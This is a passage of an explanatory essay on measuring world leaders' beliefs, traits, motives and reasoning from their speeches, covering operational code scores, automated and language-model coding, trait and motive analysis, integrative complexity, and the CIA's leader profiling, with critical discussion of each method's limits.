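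For I-3, the squares of his six shares add up to 0.31. The IQV is therefore 6/5 × 0.69 = 0.828, and I-3 is 1 − 0.828, or about 0.17, which counts as averse to risk. The reasoning is that a leader who uses many kinds of tactics risks less than one who relies on a single kind. His I-4a of 0.70 suggests that he moves fairly easily between cooperation and conflict. Three quarters of his verbs describe words and one quarter describe deeds, so I-4b is 1 − (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.50, a moderate readiness to go from talking to acting.

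Other people in his speech do 15 friendly things and 15 hostile ones, so P-1 is zero. P-2 is slightly pessimistic because others punish six times and reward only twice. The squares of the others' six category shares add up to about 0.242, so the IQV is 0.909 and P-3 is 0.09, which means that others do a bit of everything and their next move is hard to predict. The leader is the subject of 20 of the 50 verbs, so P-4 is 0.40. P-5 is 1 − (0.09 × 0.40) = 0.96, which is supposed to mean that he thinks chance plays a very large part in events.

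Some of these interpretations are hard to accept. An ambassador who only appealed for calm would have all his verbs in one category, so he would get the highest possible I-3 score for risk-taking. Putin's sentence about the bandits, scored alone, also gives an I-3 of 1, along with −1 for both I-1 and I-2. (Dyson and Parent print 0 for I-2, but their formula gives −1.) The indices would describe the old Bolsheviks even less accurately. They expected to win against enemies who were trying to destroy them, but they would count as pessimists on P-2, since it reflects only how others behave. They also thought that chance explained very little. P-5 could hardly show this, because P-3 is nearly always small and multiplying it by P-4 makes it smaller still, so almost every leader's P-5 score is close to 1.

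Several indices repeat information found in others. I-4a is 1 minus the absolute value of I-1, and P-5 adds no information beyond P-3 and P-4. Researchers therefore concentrate on P-1, I-1 and P-4, which they call the master beliefs. Dyson and Parent explain that these three cover the central questions of the code: what the other side is like, what one's own best strategy is, and who has control. For P-1 and I-1, the coder only has to tell friendly verbs from hostile ones, and for P-4 only self from other, so mistakes about the finer categories don't affect these scores.

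### Compared with whom?

To judge whether a P-4 of 0.40 is low, the analyst needs a norming group, a set of other leaders whose average scores serve as the standard. The 0-to-1 scale alone is not enough, because politicians talk a lot about other people and few leaders are the subject of close to half the verbs they use. *The VICS Test* (Luengas 2020), a master's thesis at Arizona State University, gives averages and standard deviations for 168 world politicians, using data that Schafer supplied. The last column below shows how many standard deviations the imaginary leader is from the average.

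| Index | This leader | Average | Standard deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-1 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.28 | −1.0 |
| P-2 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.22 | −1.0 |
| P-3 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.6 |
| P-4 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.11 | +1.7 |
| P-5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.02 | −0.5 |
| I-1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.34 | −0.1 |
| I-2 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | −0.3 |
| I-3 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.14 | −0.7 |
| I-4a | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.27 | +0.4 |
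| I-4b | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.0 |

Compared with the group, his P-1 of zero is low rather than neutral, because most leaders describe a friendlier world. If the scores follow a bell curve, he sees more hostility than about five leaders in six. His apparent preference for cooperation is ordinary, but his sense of control is higher than about 95 per cent of the group's.

A different norming group would change the interpretation again. Dyson and Parent compared Putin with eleven leaders of mainstream states and five of what they called rogue states, all of whom held power at some point during his time in office. The mainstream leaders averaged 0.60 on I-1 and the rogue leaders 0.35. Next to these groups, the imaginary leader's 0.30 looks like a rogue leader's score, but the 168 politicians had almost the same average as the rogue leaders, 0.346. The groups may differ because they cover different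 periods and topics, or because the researchers used different texts and versions of the coding rules. An analyst who calls a leader "cooperative" should name the comparison group.

The amount of text also matters, and twenty verbs are a small sample of how a person talks. If each verb were an independent draw, the standard error of this leader's I-1 would be about 0.21, and a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −0.12 to 0.72. He could be much more hostile or much friendlier than the average leader.

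Researchers set minimum lengths for this reason. The *FAQ* for PsyCL, a data set on leaders' psychology that Schafer built with Joshua Lambert, warns that scores from fewer than 4,000 words are unreliable. Luengas followed a looser guideline of 1,500 words and 10 to 15 codable verbs per speech. His own material had about one codable verb for every 31 words, so 4,000 words would yield about 130. An average leader would be the subject of only 27 of them. The standard error of I-1 would still be about 0.18, more than half the standard deviation between leaders. Halving the standard error would take four times as much text.

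*leadeR* (Mukaigawara and Kertzer 2026), a free package for the statistical language R, can estimate this error by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws random samples from the same speech, scores each one, and reports how much the scores vary. This measures the noise from having too little text, but it can't show whether the coder understood the text.

### The automated coder and what it misses

Researchers first coded verbs by hand, which was slow. Most now use Profiler Plus, a program from Social Science Automation, which Michael Young co-founded and heads. In *Political Leadership and Foreign Policy in Post-Cold War Israel and Turkey*, Kesgin (2011) credits the program with rapid growth in such studies. The full PsyCL data set covers more than 54 million words, far more than any team could code by hand. The program also scores the same speech the same way every time.

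Profiler Plus finds phrases with a subject and a verb and matches the verb to one of the six categories. As Luengas describes it, the program marks the subject as self if it finds a word such as "I", "we" or "us", and as other if it does not. It reasonably codes "Iran is taking over Iraq", from Donald Trump's 2015 announcement speech, as a punishment by another. But when Trump complained in January 2016 that America's allies "pay us peanuts", the program scored the remark as a reward from others, +3, because paying somebody is normally friendly. It also gave him +3 every time he said the United States protected some country, although he was arguing that the country should pay more or lose the protection.

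A speech by Boris Johnson in May 2016 gave an even stranger result. Johnson said that calling the European Union an economic project was like saying that the Italian Mafia was interested in olive oil and real estate. The program coded both halves of the comparison as friendly. In the 151-word passage that Luengas tested, it found 14 verbs and marked 11 as positive, which gave Johnson an I-1 of 1, the highest possible score.

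A 151-word text is too short for profiling a leader, and some of these errors may cancel over a longer one. Luengas suspected that they don't cancel for populists, who often express hostility in short sentences and friendly words. He scored 41 speeches by Trump, Johnson and Narendra Modi. Trump's I-1 was 0.32 and Johnson's was 0.36, both close to the norm of 0.35, while Modi's was 0.76. He had expected nationalists to score below average, so he took the results as suggestive evidence that the program is biased.

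The misread sentences are better evidence than the averages. Luengas assumed that these three men were less cooperative than other leaders, and acknowledged that testing this would require a norming group of nationalists who are not populists. The program presumably misread sarcasm in the speeches of the 168 politicians too, which would raise the norm along with the scores. The thesis's flexibility results are best left aside because of a calculation problem. Modi's I-1 of 0.76 implies an I-4a of 0.24, but Luengas reports 0.85.

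Translation is another source of error. Many leaders don't speak English in public, so researchers often code English translations of what they said. Luengas describes a 2020 forum in which Klaus Brummer and others compared human translations with Google's. They found mistakes, but no consistent bias toward friendly or hostile scores. The differences stayed within two standard deviations, and within one in one of the tests. Errors of that size could still be serious, since one standard deviation separated the imaginary leader from the average on P-1.

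The University at Albany's Leadership Analysis and Influence Operations Laboratory (LA/IO), which Young directs, does not yet consider machine translation good enough to convey implicit meaning. Its researchers are instead writing coding rules for other languages. One of them, Sercan Canbolat, has developed an operational code scheme for Arabic and helped with one for Turkish. Coding speeches in their original language avoids translation errors, but the software could still code a joke in Arabic as a literal statement.

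### From scores to games

Walker wanted to predict how two sides would act toward each other, which a list of ten scores doesn't do. He and his co-authors therefore used the master beliefs to build simple games in which two players each choose cooperation or conflict. If both cooperate, they settle, and if both choose conflict, they are deadlocked. If only one chooses conflict, that player dominates and the other submits.

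To predict a choice, the analyst needs to know how each player ranks these four outcomes. Walker's group called its rules for inferring these rankings a theory of inferences about preferences. The rules infer the leader's ranking from I-1 and P-4, and the other side's ranking, as the leader sees it, from P-1 and the other side's share of control (1 − P-4). In one common version, "high" and "low" control mean more than one standard deviation above or below the norming group's average.

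| Cooperation score | Control | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | Low | Settle, deadlock, submit, dominate |
| Above average | Average | Settle, deadlock, dominate, submit |
| Above average | High | Settle, dominate, deadlock, submit |
| Below average | Low | Dominate, settle, submit, deadlock |
| Below average | Average | Dominate, settle, deadlock, submit |
| Below average | High | Dominate, deadlock, settle, submit |

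The imaginary leader's I-1 of 0.30 is below the average of 0.35, and his control is high. He would most like to dominate, and would rather be deadlocked than settle. He sees the other side as hostile (a P-1 of 0.00, against an average of 0.27) but with less control than usual (0.60 of the verbs, against the usual 0.79). According to the table, the other side also wants to dominate but would rather submit than be deadlocked.

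In this game, conflict is better for the leader whatever the other side does, because he prefers dominating to settling and deadlock to submission. The other side prefers to give in when faced with conflict. The model therefore predicts that the leader will escalate and expect his opponent to back down.

Suppose the coder made one mistake, and one of the leader's three "oppose" verbs should have been "support". His I-1 rises from 0.30 to 0.40, which is above average, and his ranking becomes settle, dominate, deadlock, submit. Walker often solves such games with the political scientist Steven Brams's theory of moves, in which the players start from an existing situation and think several steps ahead. If both sides are cooperating, the other side could switch to conflict and dominate for a while, but the leader would answer with conflict, since he prefers deadlock to submission. The other side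 would then back down, and the leader would return to cooperation, since he prefers settling to dominating. The other side would end up where it started, so it has no reason to switch to conflict. The leader has no reason to switch either, because he already has the outcome he likes best.

A difference of one verb in 50 changed the forecast from escalation to stable cooperation. Each verb would matter less in a longer text, but the rules would still convert a continuous score into a yes or no, and many leaders have scores near the average. An analyst who uses these games should at least report whether a small change in the counts would change the ranking. The game above also describes only one leader's beliefs. To forecast what both sides will do, the analyst has to score the opponent's speeches as well, and the opponent's beliefs may imply a different game.

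### Could a language model do the coding?

Nobody appears to have published a tool that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to code speeches for the operational code, even though these models can often recognize sarcasm and might seem an obvious replacement for Profiler Plus. The *leadeR* package produces all ten scores, but it relies on spaCy, a conventional program for analyzing grammar. The University at Albany lists a project in which researchers, led by a team at Xiamen University, have language models imitate the speech of national presidents. They plan to judge how faithful the imitations are using several measures, including operational code scores, but something other than the language model has to do the coding.

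The closest evidence comes from political event coding, in which a coder reads a news report and classifies what one party did to another. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 1,033 such examples. The distinctions resemble those in VICS. If an activist announces a hunger strike, the correct label is "threat". If he carries it out, the label is "protest", and if he ends it after negotiations, the label is "concession".

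He and colleagues measured performance with macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. Given only the category names, the models averaged 0.89 at telling cooperation from conflict, 0.60 when they also had to separate words from deeds, and 0.46 when choosing among 15 kinds of act. A detailed codebook with examples raised these scores to 0.91, 0.81 and 0.63. An older system built specially for the task scored 0.82 on the 15 categories.

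This suggests that even a small model might produce usable VICS scores for P-1 and I-1, which depend only on telling friendly acts from hostile ones. Scores for the indices that depend on all six categories would be less reliable. The test was also easier than VICS coding in one respect, because the researchers told the models who was acting on whom. A VICS coder has to work that out from the speech, and P-4 depends entirely on getting it right.

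He and colleagues also found that the models didn't always follow the codebook. Reversing only the order of its entries changed 21 per cent of the answers on a sample of 312 examples. Some of those changes may have been between neighboring categories, which would not affect P-1 and I-1. But since one verb changed the game above, anyone who uses a model for this work should run it with the codebook in several orders and check how much the scores change.

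Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, had already identified a likely reason for such behavior. A model may apply the ordinary meaning of "protest" instead of the researcher's definition. For example, one major American data set counts rallies in support of a politician as protests, while another widely used codebook excludes them. Halterman and Keith tested four open models on codebooks for American protests, violence in Pakistan and party manifestos, and found that the models had trouble following the definitions. Further training on hand-coded examples improved performance by up to 55 per cent.

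Both studies used models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, which may well do better. But a more perceptive model's scores would be hard to compare with the existing norms. Under the literal rules, "we protect Saudi Arabia" is a reward. A model that took account of Trump's complaint might code it as opposition, which would probably be closer to what he meant. His I-1 would then fall, but the 168 politicians in the norming group would keep their scores from the literal rules. He would look more hostile than they do partly because his speeches were coded differently. Before comparing him with anyone, researchers would have to run the norming group's speeches through the same model.

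## What do traits, motives and complexity in a leader's speech reveal?

Walker's verb counts measure what a leader believes about politics. Other researchers count different features of the same speeches and interviews to learn how a leader deals with people, what he wants, and how many sides of a question he sees. In *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders*, edited by Post (2003), the people who developed the main methods explain them.

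### Seven traits and a leadership style

Margaret Hermann, a political psychologist who sat on the advisory panel of Post's unit at the CIA, developed Leadership Trait Analysis. She prefers interviews to speeches because a leader answering a reporter gets less help from speechwriters. The analyst collects at least 50 answers of 100 words or more, given at different times and on different subjects. In each answer, the coder finds every word or phrase that could show a given trait and calculates the share that does. The leader's score for that trait is the average share across all the answers.

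| Trait | What the score measures | Average | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in one's ability to control events | Share of verbs in which the speaker or his group plans or starts an action | 0.44 | below 0.30 | above 0.58 |
| Need for power | Share of verbs in which the speaker or his group tries to gain or keep influence over others | 0.50 | below 0.37 | above 0.62 |
| Self-confidence | Share of "I", "me", "my" and similar pronouns that show the speaker starting something, having authority or receiving approval | 0.62 | below 0.44 | above 0.81 |
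| Conceptual complexity | Words like "possibility" as a share of these plus words like "absolutely" | 0.44 | below 0.32 | above 0.56 |
| Task focus | Words like "proposal" as a share of these plus words about feelings and relationships, like "appreciation" | 0.59 | below 0.46 | above 0.71 |
| In-group bias | Share of references to the speaker's own group that praise it, call it strong or defend its honor | 0.42 | below 0.32 | above 0.53 |
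| Distrust of others | Share of references to outsiders that show suspicion or call their acts harmful | 0.41 | below 0.25 | above 0.56 |

The averages come from a norming group of 87 heads of state, and "low" and "high" mean more than one standard deviation below or above the average.

Suppose a president says, "I will drive the rebels out of our great country, but they will certainly attack again." One of the two verbs describes a forceful act of his own, so he scores 0.50 on both control and need for power. "I" counts toward self-confidence, "our great country" toward in-group bias and "the rebels" toward distrust, so he scores 1 on all three. He scores 0 on complexity because of "certainly", and no words in the sentence count toward task focus. Analysts average scores over 50 answers because a single answer can produce such extremes. Even then, an answer that mentions outsiders once can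 only score 0 or 1 on distrust, and it counts as much as one that mentions them ten times.

Hermann combines the seven scores into eight leadership styles by asking how the leader responds to constraints, how open he is to information, and what motivates him. A leader who scores high on both control and need for power tends to challenge constraints, while one who scores low on both tends to respect them. A leader whose complexity is higher than his self-confidence is open to information, and one with the reverse pattern is closed. High task focus means he cares most about solving problems, and low task focus means he cares most about relationships. In-group bias and distrust also indicate whether he sees the world mainly as a source of threats or of opportunities.

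| Constraints and information | Focus on problems | Focus on relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges constraints, closed | Expansionistic | Evangelistic |
| Challenges constraints, open | Actively independent | Directive |
| Respects constraints, closed | Incremental | Influential |
| Respects constraints, open | Opportunistic | Collegial |

Hermann's example is Hafez al-Assad, who ruled Syria from 1971 to 2000. He scored high on control, need for power and task focus, and higher on complexity than on self-confidence, which makes him "actively independent". She would expect such a leader to guard his own and his country's freedom of maneuver, and to watch an adversary carefully before acting.

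The average head of state scores 0.62 on self-confidence and 0.44 on complexity, so applying the openness rule to the raw scores would classify the average leader as closed. It makes more sense to compare each score with the norming group first.

Many leaders don't fit neatly into the table. If scores follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent of leaders are moderate on any one trait. Control and need for power are nearly unrelated among the 87 heads of state (a correlation of 0.17), so nearly half of leaders should be moderate on both. Hermann expects these leaders to challenge constraints in some situations and respect them in others, so their scores alone aren't enough to predict what they will do.

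To test the method, Hermann used her profiles of 21 leaders to rate how each was likely to behave, and compared her ratings with those of journalists and former officials who had observed or dealt with them. The correlations averaged 0.84, which is very high. But Hermann presumably knew the leaders' reputations when she made her ratings. The test also compared opinions about leaders' styles, and a correct opinion of a leader's style may not predict what he will decide.

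Kesgin compared trait scores with records of what governments did, which he noted researchers had rarely done. He profiled every prime minister of Israel and Turkey from late 1991 to 2009 and found that distrust of others helped predict conflictual foreign policy. This is useful evidence for one of the seven traits, but both countries are in a dangerous region, where prime ministers may have good reasons both to distrust their neighbors and to confront them.

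The style labels are harder to use. In *Profiling the President*, White classified Donald Trump as expansionistic and used his profile to explain four nationalistic policies he had already adopted. Hermann defines an expansionistic leader as one who wants to extend his own and his state's span of control. Someone with only the label in January 2017 might have forecast new foreign commitments, but White describes Trump moving toward isolationism and withdrawing from the Trans-Pacific Partnership and the Paris climate agreement. One can reconcile these withdrawals with the label by saying they freed Trump from outside control, but that is easier to see afterward.

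The psychiatrist Walter Weintraub counted grammatical features he had first studied in psychiatric patients. He took frequent qualifiers, such as "I think" and "kind of", as a sign of indecision, and frequent retractors, such as "but" and "however", as a sign that a person has trouble sticking to decisions. In the Watergate transcripts, Richard Nixon's speech was indistinguishable from that of depressed patients. Weintraub reported that Nixon's usual style returned after the crisis, so the counts seem to have reflected strain, but they don't show what a leader under strain will do.

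### Power, achievement and affiliation

David Winter, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, measures what leaders want by counting motive imagery. His coders look for phrases about achievement (excellence or doing something new), affiliation (friendly relations) and power (having an effect on other people, or reputation).

One of Winter's examples of power imagery is a warning that a country's "good name" would never recover from the disgrace of accepting a certain bargain. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, wrote nearly the same thing in July 1914 when he rejected a German offer. The warning counts as power imagery because it expresses concern about prestige, even though it contains no threat. Unsolicited advice also counts.

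The coder divides the number of images by the length of the text to get a rate per thousand words. John F. Kennedy's inaugural address had 11.81 power images per thousand words, while the average for American presidents' first inaugurals was 6.49, with a standard deviation of 2.01. Winter converts such rates to a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10:

50 + 10 × (11.81 − 6.49) / 2.01 ≈ 76

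That is a very high score, but it is based on only 16 images in a speech of about 1,355 words. If images occur independently and at random, the standard error of that count is about 4 images, or 3 per thousand words, which is more than the standard deviation between presidents.

Across the presidents, power imagery in the inaugural address correlated at 0.52 with taking the country into a war, and affiliation imagery correlated at 0.43 with signing an arms limitation treaty. Kennedy scored about 78 on affiliation, so the two results point in opposite directions for him. Winter himself calls the causal link between a president's imagery and war complex and tenuous. A president who takes office when war already looks likely has reason to talk about strength.

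Winter also compared crises. For July 1914 he scored messages between the British and German governments, and for the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 he scored statements and letters exchanged by Kennedy and Khrushchev. *War Motives*, a set of charts and tables of his results, gives the standardized power score minus the standardized affiliation score:

| Crisis | Early | Late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
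| July 1914 | −8.33 | 3.33 | +11.66 |
| Cuba, 1962 | 10.67 | −10.50 | −21.17 |

The changes go in the directions Winter predicted, but early in the Cuban crisis the balance was tilted much further toward power than it was even at the end of July 1914. An analyst who judged by those levels would have expected war over Cuba and peace in 1914. Kennedy and Khrushchev worked out a settlement in some of the late Cuban messages, so the friendlier language may have been part of the settlement rather than an early sign of it. The 1914 comparison also leaves out Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, whose quarrel set off the war.

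Winter's larger study matched nine crises that ended in war with nine that did not. He paired the Mexican-American War with the peaceful settlement of the Oregon boundary, for instance, and Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait with its 1961 threat to annex the country. Because the kinds of surviving documents vary so much between periods, he compared similar documents within each pair. The war crises had more power imagery (F = 18.11) and less affiliation imagery (F = 15.31). F compares the variation between the groups with the variation within them, and chance would produce values this large less than once in a thousand tests. These values do not measure how many of the nine wars an analyst would have identified correctly.

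The diagram *A Motivational-Perceptual Model of the Conflict Escalation Process* shows Winter's theory that power imagery helps to cause escalation. One government's messages express more concern with power, and the other government exaggerates this and feels threatened. It replies with more power imagery of its own, which the first government also exaggerates. Winter found similar distortion in newspaper reports of speeches by Abraham Lincoln and Jefferson Davis in 1861. By quoting selectively, newspapers made the other side's leader sound more concerned with power than he had been, and their own side's leader less so.

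Researchers measured power imagery in the US Senate debates before seven votes on war, including the authorizations to use force against Iraq after it invaded Kuwait and again in 2002. Senators who voted for war used more power imagery than those who voted against it in all seven debates, and significantly more in three. A dangerous situation can't explain this difference, because both sides faced the same one. But it is hard to argue for a war without talking about force, so the imagery may come from the argument rather than a deeper motive.

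*Implicit motives and conflict intensity* (2026), a meta-analysis of 24 studies with a combined sample of 1,258, describes the link between power imagery and more intense conflict as empirically supported, but calls the link between affiliation imagery and less intense conflict contentious. This is a reason not to rely much on friendly language as a sign that a crisis will pass.

### How many sides of a question

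The psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock study how leaders reason by scoring texts for integrative complexity. The score measures how many viewpoints or dimensions a text distinguishes (differentiation) and how far it connects them (integration). A supporter and an opponent of a war can get the same score. The sentences below illustrate the scale with an imaginary naval dispute.

| Score | What the passage does | Illustration |
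|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees one side | They are aggressors, and only force will stop them. |
| 3 | Sees two sides without connecting them | They threaten our ships, but they also have reason to fear our bases. |
| 5 | Connects the sides | The bases that protect our ships also give them a reason to threaten our ships, so we have to trade one risk against the other. |
| 7 | Uses a general principle to organize the connections | Defenses that deter an ambitious rival can provoke a frightened one, so how many bases we need depends on which they are, and our own conduct may change that. |

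Scores of 2, 4 and 6 are for passages that only hint at the next level. The coder usually scores at least five randomly chosen paragraphs for each person and period, and averages the scores. Unlike Hermann's complexity score, which comes from a list of words, this one requires the coder to understand the passage. The word "absolutely" may suggest a 1, but it isn't enough to determine the score. Trainees must practice until their scores correlate at 0.85 or higher with an expert's.

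In 1977 Suedfeld and Tetlock compared five crises and found that leaders' complexity fell between the early phase and the climax in the two that ended in war (1914 and Korea in 1950). It held steady or rose in the three that didn't (the Agadir crisis of 1911, the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis). But if two of five crises show a fall, they will be the two that ended in war one time in ten by chance alone.

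In later work, Suedfeld, Tetlock and a colleague found that the complexity of Israeli and Arab speeches at the United Nations dropped markedly in the few months before major wars in the Middle East. In a 1988 study of surprise attacks, Suedfeld and Susan Bluck found that complexity fell beforehand in the attacking country but not in its victim. This is perhaps the most interesting result for an intelligence service, because a government planning a surprise attack has every reason to sound as reasonable as usual, and these governments apparently failed to do so.

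The chapter on complexity in Post's volume reports the direction of these changes but not their effect sizes. It does give figures for the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, whose complexity fell from 4.60 at Antietam in 1862 to 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864. By then Lee had been at war for three years and was running out of men and supplies. Suedfeld attributes such falls to severe and prolonged stress, which uses up the energy that complex thinking requires.

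Complexity also falls when no war is coming. It drops in students as an exam approaches and in politicians during election campaigns. American and Soviet leaders' complexity dropped in the months before both major Berlin crises, neither of which led to war. In the Cuban missile crisis, a study of Kennedy's inner circle found that complexity rose and then fell as the options narrowed. The exceptions were Kennedy and his brother Robert, who alone in the group knew of the secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey. An analyst listening to the other advisers might well have taken their falling scores as a sign of war, days before the crisis ended peacefully.

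Low complexity does not mean poor judgment. At the Munich conference in 1938, Neville Chamberlain showed fairly high complexity and Hitler showed low complexity, yet Hitler outmaneuvered him. Winston Churchill's simpler view of Nazi Germany turned out to be right.

### Could anyone have used the scores as a warning?

In all these crisis studies, the researchers already knew which crises had ended in war, so the results are retrodictions. Winter recommends hiding names and dates from coders and shuffling the documents, which keeps hindsight out of the scoring. But hindsight still affects how researchers choose the crises and divide them into phases. An analyst working during a crisis doesn't know whether it is early or late, because that depends on when it will end.

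The cases are also few, and they overlap. Winter's nine pairs and Suedfeld and Tetlock's five crises both include the outbreak of the First World War, and both use the Cuban missile crisis as a leading example of a peaceful outcome. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had been tested on different crises.

Matching each war with a peaceful crisis creates a further problem for forecasting, because half the crises in such a sample end in war. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80 per cent of crises that lead to war and 20 per cent of those that do not. In Winter's paired design, 80 per cent of the crises with the sign would lead to war. But if only one crisis in twenty leads to war, then among 1,000 crises the sign would appear in 40 of the 50 that do and 190 of the 950 that do not. Only 40 of the 230 crises with the sign, or about 17 per cent,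 would lead to war. A government might still want to know that the risk had risen from 5 to 17 per cent, but it should not mobilize its army on that evidence.

Researchers have proposed using the scores in real time. In Post's volume, Suedfeld and his co-authors suggest that monitoring complexity might warn observers of a change in a leader's strategy. SIWPS, an institute for war and peace studies at Columbia University, announced a talk in which Winter would discuss doing the same with power imagery and related measures. Neither the chapter nor the announcement describes a war forecast in this way. In 1991 Winter, Hermann, Weintraub and Walker published predictions about George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev, and then a follow-up that compared them with events. These predictions concerned how the two men tended to behave, not whether a particular attack was coming.

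A proper test is much easier to run now that software does the coding. The University at Albany has a data set with trait, motive and complexity scores for more than 700 leaders, and Michael Young published a study of automated motive scoring and crisis behavior in 2024. His laboratory is also examining whether the rhetoric of three terrorist groups in the Middle East can predict their next attack. It uses survival analysis, a statistical method that estimates how the chance of an event changes over time. This method takes account of the long periods without an attack, when false alarms occur, which a comparison of wars with peaceful crises does not. To show that the scores give warning of attacks, the researchers would still have to set an alarm threshold in advance and apply it to attacks that have not yet happened.

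## How does the CIA build a leader's profile?

The CIA has used word counts too, but mostly when it had little other evidence. If a coup brought an unknown colonel to power and the White House wanted an assessment that week, his speeches or a single press conference might be all it had. With more time, the agency preferred to combine a leader's life history with a clinician's reading of his character. Jerrold Post developed this method and spent 21 years running the unit that used it.

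### From a pilot program to a permanent office

Post had two earlier studies to build on. In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer wrote a profile of Hitler for the OSS, the wartime forerunner of the CIA, that traced Hitler's conduct to his early life. In 1960 the CIA gathered about twenty psychiatrists, psychologists and internists to study Nikita Khrushchev from films, speeches and interviews. They concentrated on how he behaved as leader. Bryant Wedge, a psychiatrist on the panel, summarized their findings for John F. Kennedy before the Vienna summit of 1961. He called Khrushchev a chronic optimistic opportunist and an impulsive man who could tolerate disagreement, but said it was pointless to try to persuade him. According to Post, Wedge did not know who read his memo.

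In the spring of 1965, Post was finishing his psychiatric training and had a job waiting at Harvard Medical School. He recalled in The GW Hatchet's *Tapping the political psyche* that an acquaintance invited him to lunch to discuss a different job but refused to talk about it in the restaurant. The acquaintance then led him by car to a spot overlooking the Potomac and produced a secrecy agreement. Post expected to stay at the CIA for two years.

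Jerrold Post's pilot program began among the psychiatrists in the CIA's medical office. The agency later moved it to the Directorate of Intelligence, which writes analysis for the rest of the government, and named it the Center for the Analysis of Personality and Political Behavior. Its lead analysts had doctorates in psychiatry, psychology, anthropology, political science, sociology or history. For each profile, Post paired a psychologist or psychiatrist with someone who knew the region. In Brookings' *Jerrold Post*, written the week after Post died in 2020, a former colleague gives an example of why this mattered. Ayatollah Khomeini filled his speeches with references to events in early Islamic history, and an analyst who did not recognize them could not follow what he meant.

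The center chose its subjects by regularly asking senior officials which leaders interested them most. Analysts compared authorized biographies with unauthorized ones to see how a leader wanted to be seen and where the truth might differ. They also questioned ambassadors who had dealt with him, because embassy reports covered arms purchases and economic plans but rarely personality. The government's biographical files usually began when the leader took power, so they left out the earlier years, which interested psychiatrists most.

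Word counts could also help in comparing several people. Before Leonid Brezhnev's successor was known, Margaret Hermann compared the candidates' scores to work out which was likely to be the most rigid and which the most flexible.

The program nearly ended after Post left in 1986. Tsao's *In Memoriam* (2021), a tribute to Post and his colleague Laurence Cove, credits Cove, a child psychiatrist who joined in the mid-1980s, with keeping it going through years of turmoil. The end of the Cold War brought budget cuts. By the late 1990s, the VIP Medical Analysis Center managed the work. After further reorganizations, the work passed to the Medical, Psychological, and Health Security Center, which Tsao headed when he wrote the tribute.

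The CIA now produces two kinds of document, as Ursula Wilder, a clinical psychologist at the agency, explained on SpyCast's *A CIA Psychologist on the Minds of World Leaders, Pt. 1* (2024). The leadership profile is a political biography that fits on both sides of one page, and officials ask for it more than for anything else the agency writes. The psychological assessment goes deeper and has far fewer readers. Only licensed clinicians write it, with help from analysts who know the country.

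### The five parts of a profile

Post's outline for a full profile starts with two timelines, one of the leader's life and one of his country's history. The analyst compares them to see how old the future leader was when important events happened. King Hussein of Jordan was fifteen when an assassin killed his grandfather, King Abdullah, beside him at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem. A bullet also hit Hussein, but reportedly struck a medal his grandfather had given him that day. Post thought this probably contributed a great deal to Hussein's sense of destiny. A profile may spend several pages on such an event and one sentence on the next five years. This first part also covers the leader's family, childhood heroes and mentors, as well as his early successes and failures, which Post believed leaders weigh too heavily in later decisions.

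The second part describes the leader's personality. It covers his health, drinking, intelligence, moods, conscience and closest relationships. The analyst also tries to determine why he wanted office. A man who wants to use power may bargain differently from one who wants a place in history, or one who simply enjoys being president.

The third part, on worldview, covers many of the same topics as the operational code, including the leader's beliefs about power and his view of the United States. But Post warned analysts that some leaders have no core political philosophy. In the fourth part, on leadership style, the analyst asks, for example, whether the leader lets his advisers challenge a decision or only uses them to collect information, and whether he decides differently in a crisis.

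In the last part, the outlook, the analyst estimates which way the leader's personality will incline him on the main issues and how he will get on with particular foreign leaders. A busy president might never read that far, and the CIA now puts its main judgment first.

### From a boyhood to a forecast

To forecast a leader's behavior from their life history, the analyst looks for a formative experience, checks whether the leader's reaction to it recurs in later conduct, and works out which current issues are likely to trigger it. Menachem Begin, for instance, lost much of his family in the Holocaust and vowed "never again", so Post's analysts expected him to hold firm whenever he felt somebody was forcing him to yield.

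Post did not expect personality to affect every decision. His example is Chiang Ching-kuo, president of Taiwan from 1978 to 1988, who chose excellent economists as advisers and listened to them. Personality did affect his policy toward mainland China, because his political mentor was his father, Chiang Kai-shek, whom the Communists had driven off the mainland. Post wrote that relations with the mainland could not improve until the son died. This is the kind of if-then pattern that Mischel recommended looking for, and it is specific enough to check, though Post was only partly right. Chiang always refused official talks with Beijing, but in November 1987, two months before he died, he allowed people in Taiwan to visit relatives on the mainland.

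Post also believed that a leader who learns he may not have long to live will hurry to achieve what he dreamed of when he was young. Yasir Arafat agreed to the Oslo negotiations with Israel after surviving an air crash in 1992 and having emergency brain surgery. King Hussein of Jordan made peace with Israel after losing a kidney to cancer. In Post's account, the Shah of Iran learned in 1973 that he had a slow-growing cancer, then quadrupled oil revenues and pushed modernization so fast that he destabilized the country.

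The Shah's case doesn't fit the rule. Oil prices quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974, but the French specialists who diagnosed his cancer first examined him in May 1974. Drawing the two timelines that Post recommended would have exposed the problem. The other two cases have the right order but have other explanations. Arafat's organization was short of money because the Gulf states cut off its funds after he sided with Iraq in 1990, and Hussein signed his treaty only after Arafat made it much safer for an Arab king to do so.

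Knowing how a life turned out also makes it easy to find a meaningful childhood scene. Indira Gandhi recalled repeatedly marching toy soldiers into a fire as a girl. Post suggested that this showed an early bent for conflict and perhaps even foreshadowed her "martyr's death". He placed the assassination in the Golden Temple, the Sikh shrine at Amritsar, but her bodyguards shot her in the garden of her New Delhi residence. Many children play similar games, but nobody looks for signs of a future prime minister in their play.

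### Three characters under stress

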